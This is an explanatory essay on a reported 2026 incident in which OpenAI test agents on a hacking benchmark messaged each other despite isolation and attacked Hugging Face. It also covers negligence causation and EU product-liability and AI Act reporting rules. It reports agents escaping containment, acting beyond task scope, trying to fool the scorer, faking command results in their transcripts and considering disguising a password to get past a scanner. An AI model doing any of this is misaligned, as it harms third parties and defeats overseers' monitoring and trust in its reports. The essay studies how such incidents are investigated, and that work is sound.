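In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. An agent passes a task by using a specified vulnerability to retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model powered about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

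OpenAI investigated the attack and invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at the company for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

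Both accounts of the agents' motives rest on such records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. A language model classified the agents, and the researchers had no time to check the results closely. OpenAI's technical report says instead that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, much as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

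The investigators' report describes no reruns with changed conditions to test the agents' motives. The investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was sensible containment, but it prevented the most useful experiments. An isolated copy with no connection to real systems could have allowed those experiments while keeping the model contained. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR had said a full investigation should answer this question and determine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expected such an investigation to take weeks or months.

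Investigators can use the transcripts to choose what to change in a rerun. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcript alone can't show whether either reason affected its decision. To test both, an investigator could restore an agent at the point where it first read the message board and run it many times in each of four versions, with a solvable or an impossible task and with or without the other agents' messages.

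OpenAI has statistical evidence on the impossible tasks. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. But nobody made an impossible task solvable while keeping everything else the same. Time spent may explain part of the difference, since agents probably spend longer on unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the message board more often.

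A mistaken belief about scoring may have mattered too. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. They didn't think this would be enough, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't switched on this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. If the instructions had made this clear, many agents might have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone. That would have prevented the harm by making cheating easier, without making the agents any more honest.

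OpenAI's reruns concern prevention. It built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could drop to less than one percent of its original level when OpenAI used the system prompt and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, so the result may not apply to the research model that led the attack. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the software together, so it's unclear which change helped.

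OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before they happen, on recordings from the attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. But a recording can't show what an agent would have done after the reviewer blocked it. When a scanner rejected a file containing a password, for example, one agent considered disguising the password. To find out whether the reviewer would have stopped the attack, OpenAI would have to let the agents continue after each refusal.

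To find the origin of the behaviour, OpenAI looked at earlier training runs. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during one of them, and that training had sometimes rewarded such attempts. The rewards plausibly taught the model to do this. Training a similar model without them would be a stronger test.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent faked the result of a command. All the cases they detected were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Some activity was missing because the agents' containers had reset. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds,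 but the worst was about nine hours off. Any claim that one agent's message caused another agent's action depends on these times, because the message has to come first.

### Liability and reporting law

In negligence, a claimant normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened but for the defendant's breach of duty. The alleged breach determines which counterfactual is relevant. If the breach was selling the car without a lens hood, the court has to ask what would have happened with one, and a counterfactual about lighter rain is irrelevant. Where two faults were each enough to cause the harm, neither passes the but-for test, and many courts make an exception.

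"Probably" means a chance of more than 50 percent. If the breach was mentioning a deadline to the file agent, the claimant could meet this standard, since at least 75 percent of the violations would not have happened without the mention. Comparing violation rates can guarantee a chance above 50 percent only if the breach more than doubled the rate. Some courts have used this rule in cases about toxic substances.

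The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) doesn't require proof of negligence. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous directive. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, and to present it in an understandable way. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

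The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. A counterfactual could help the claimant show that likelihood. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the car would have hit the pedestrian even if it had braked at once. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

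The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their providers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would forbid the overnight repair of the toy network if the Act's high-risk duties applied to it.

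An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little effect before then. Cars are largely outside these duties because separate EU vehicle legislation governs them. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. It is less clear how this requirement applies to a model that a company uses only internally, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

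It is also unclear whether any court has weighed a computed counterfactual about a neural network. A court that does will have to guard against selective or manipulated explanations. It could appoint an expert to hold a sealed copy of the network, have both sides name the alternatives they want tested, and publish all the results.
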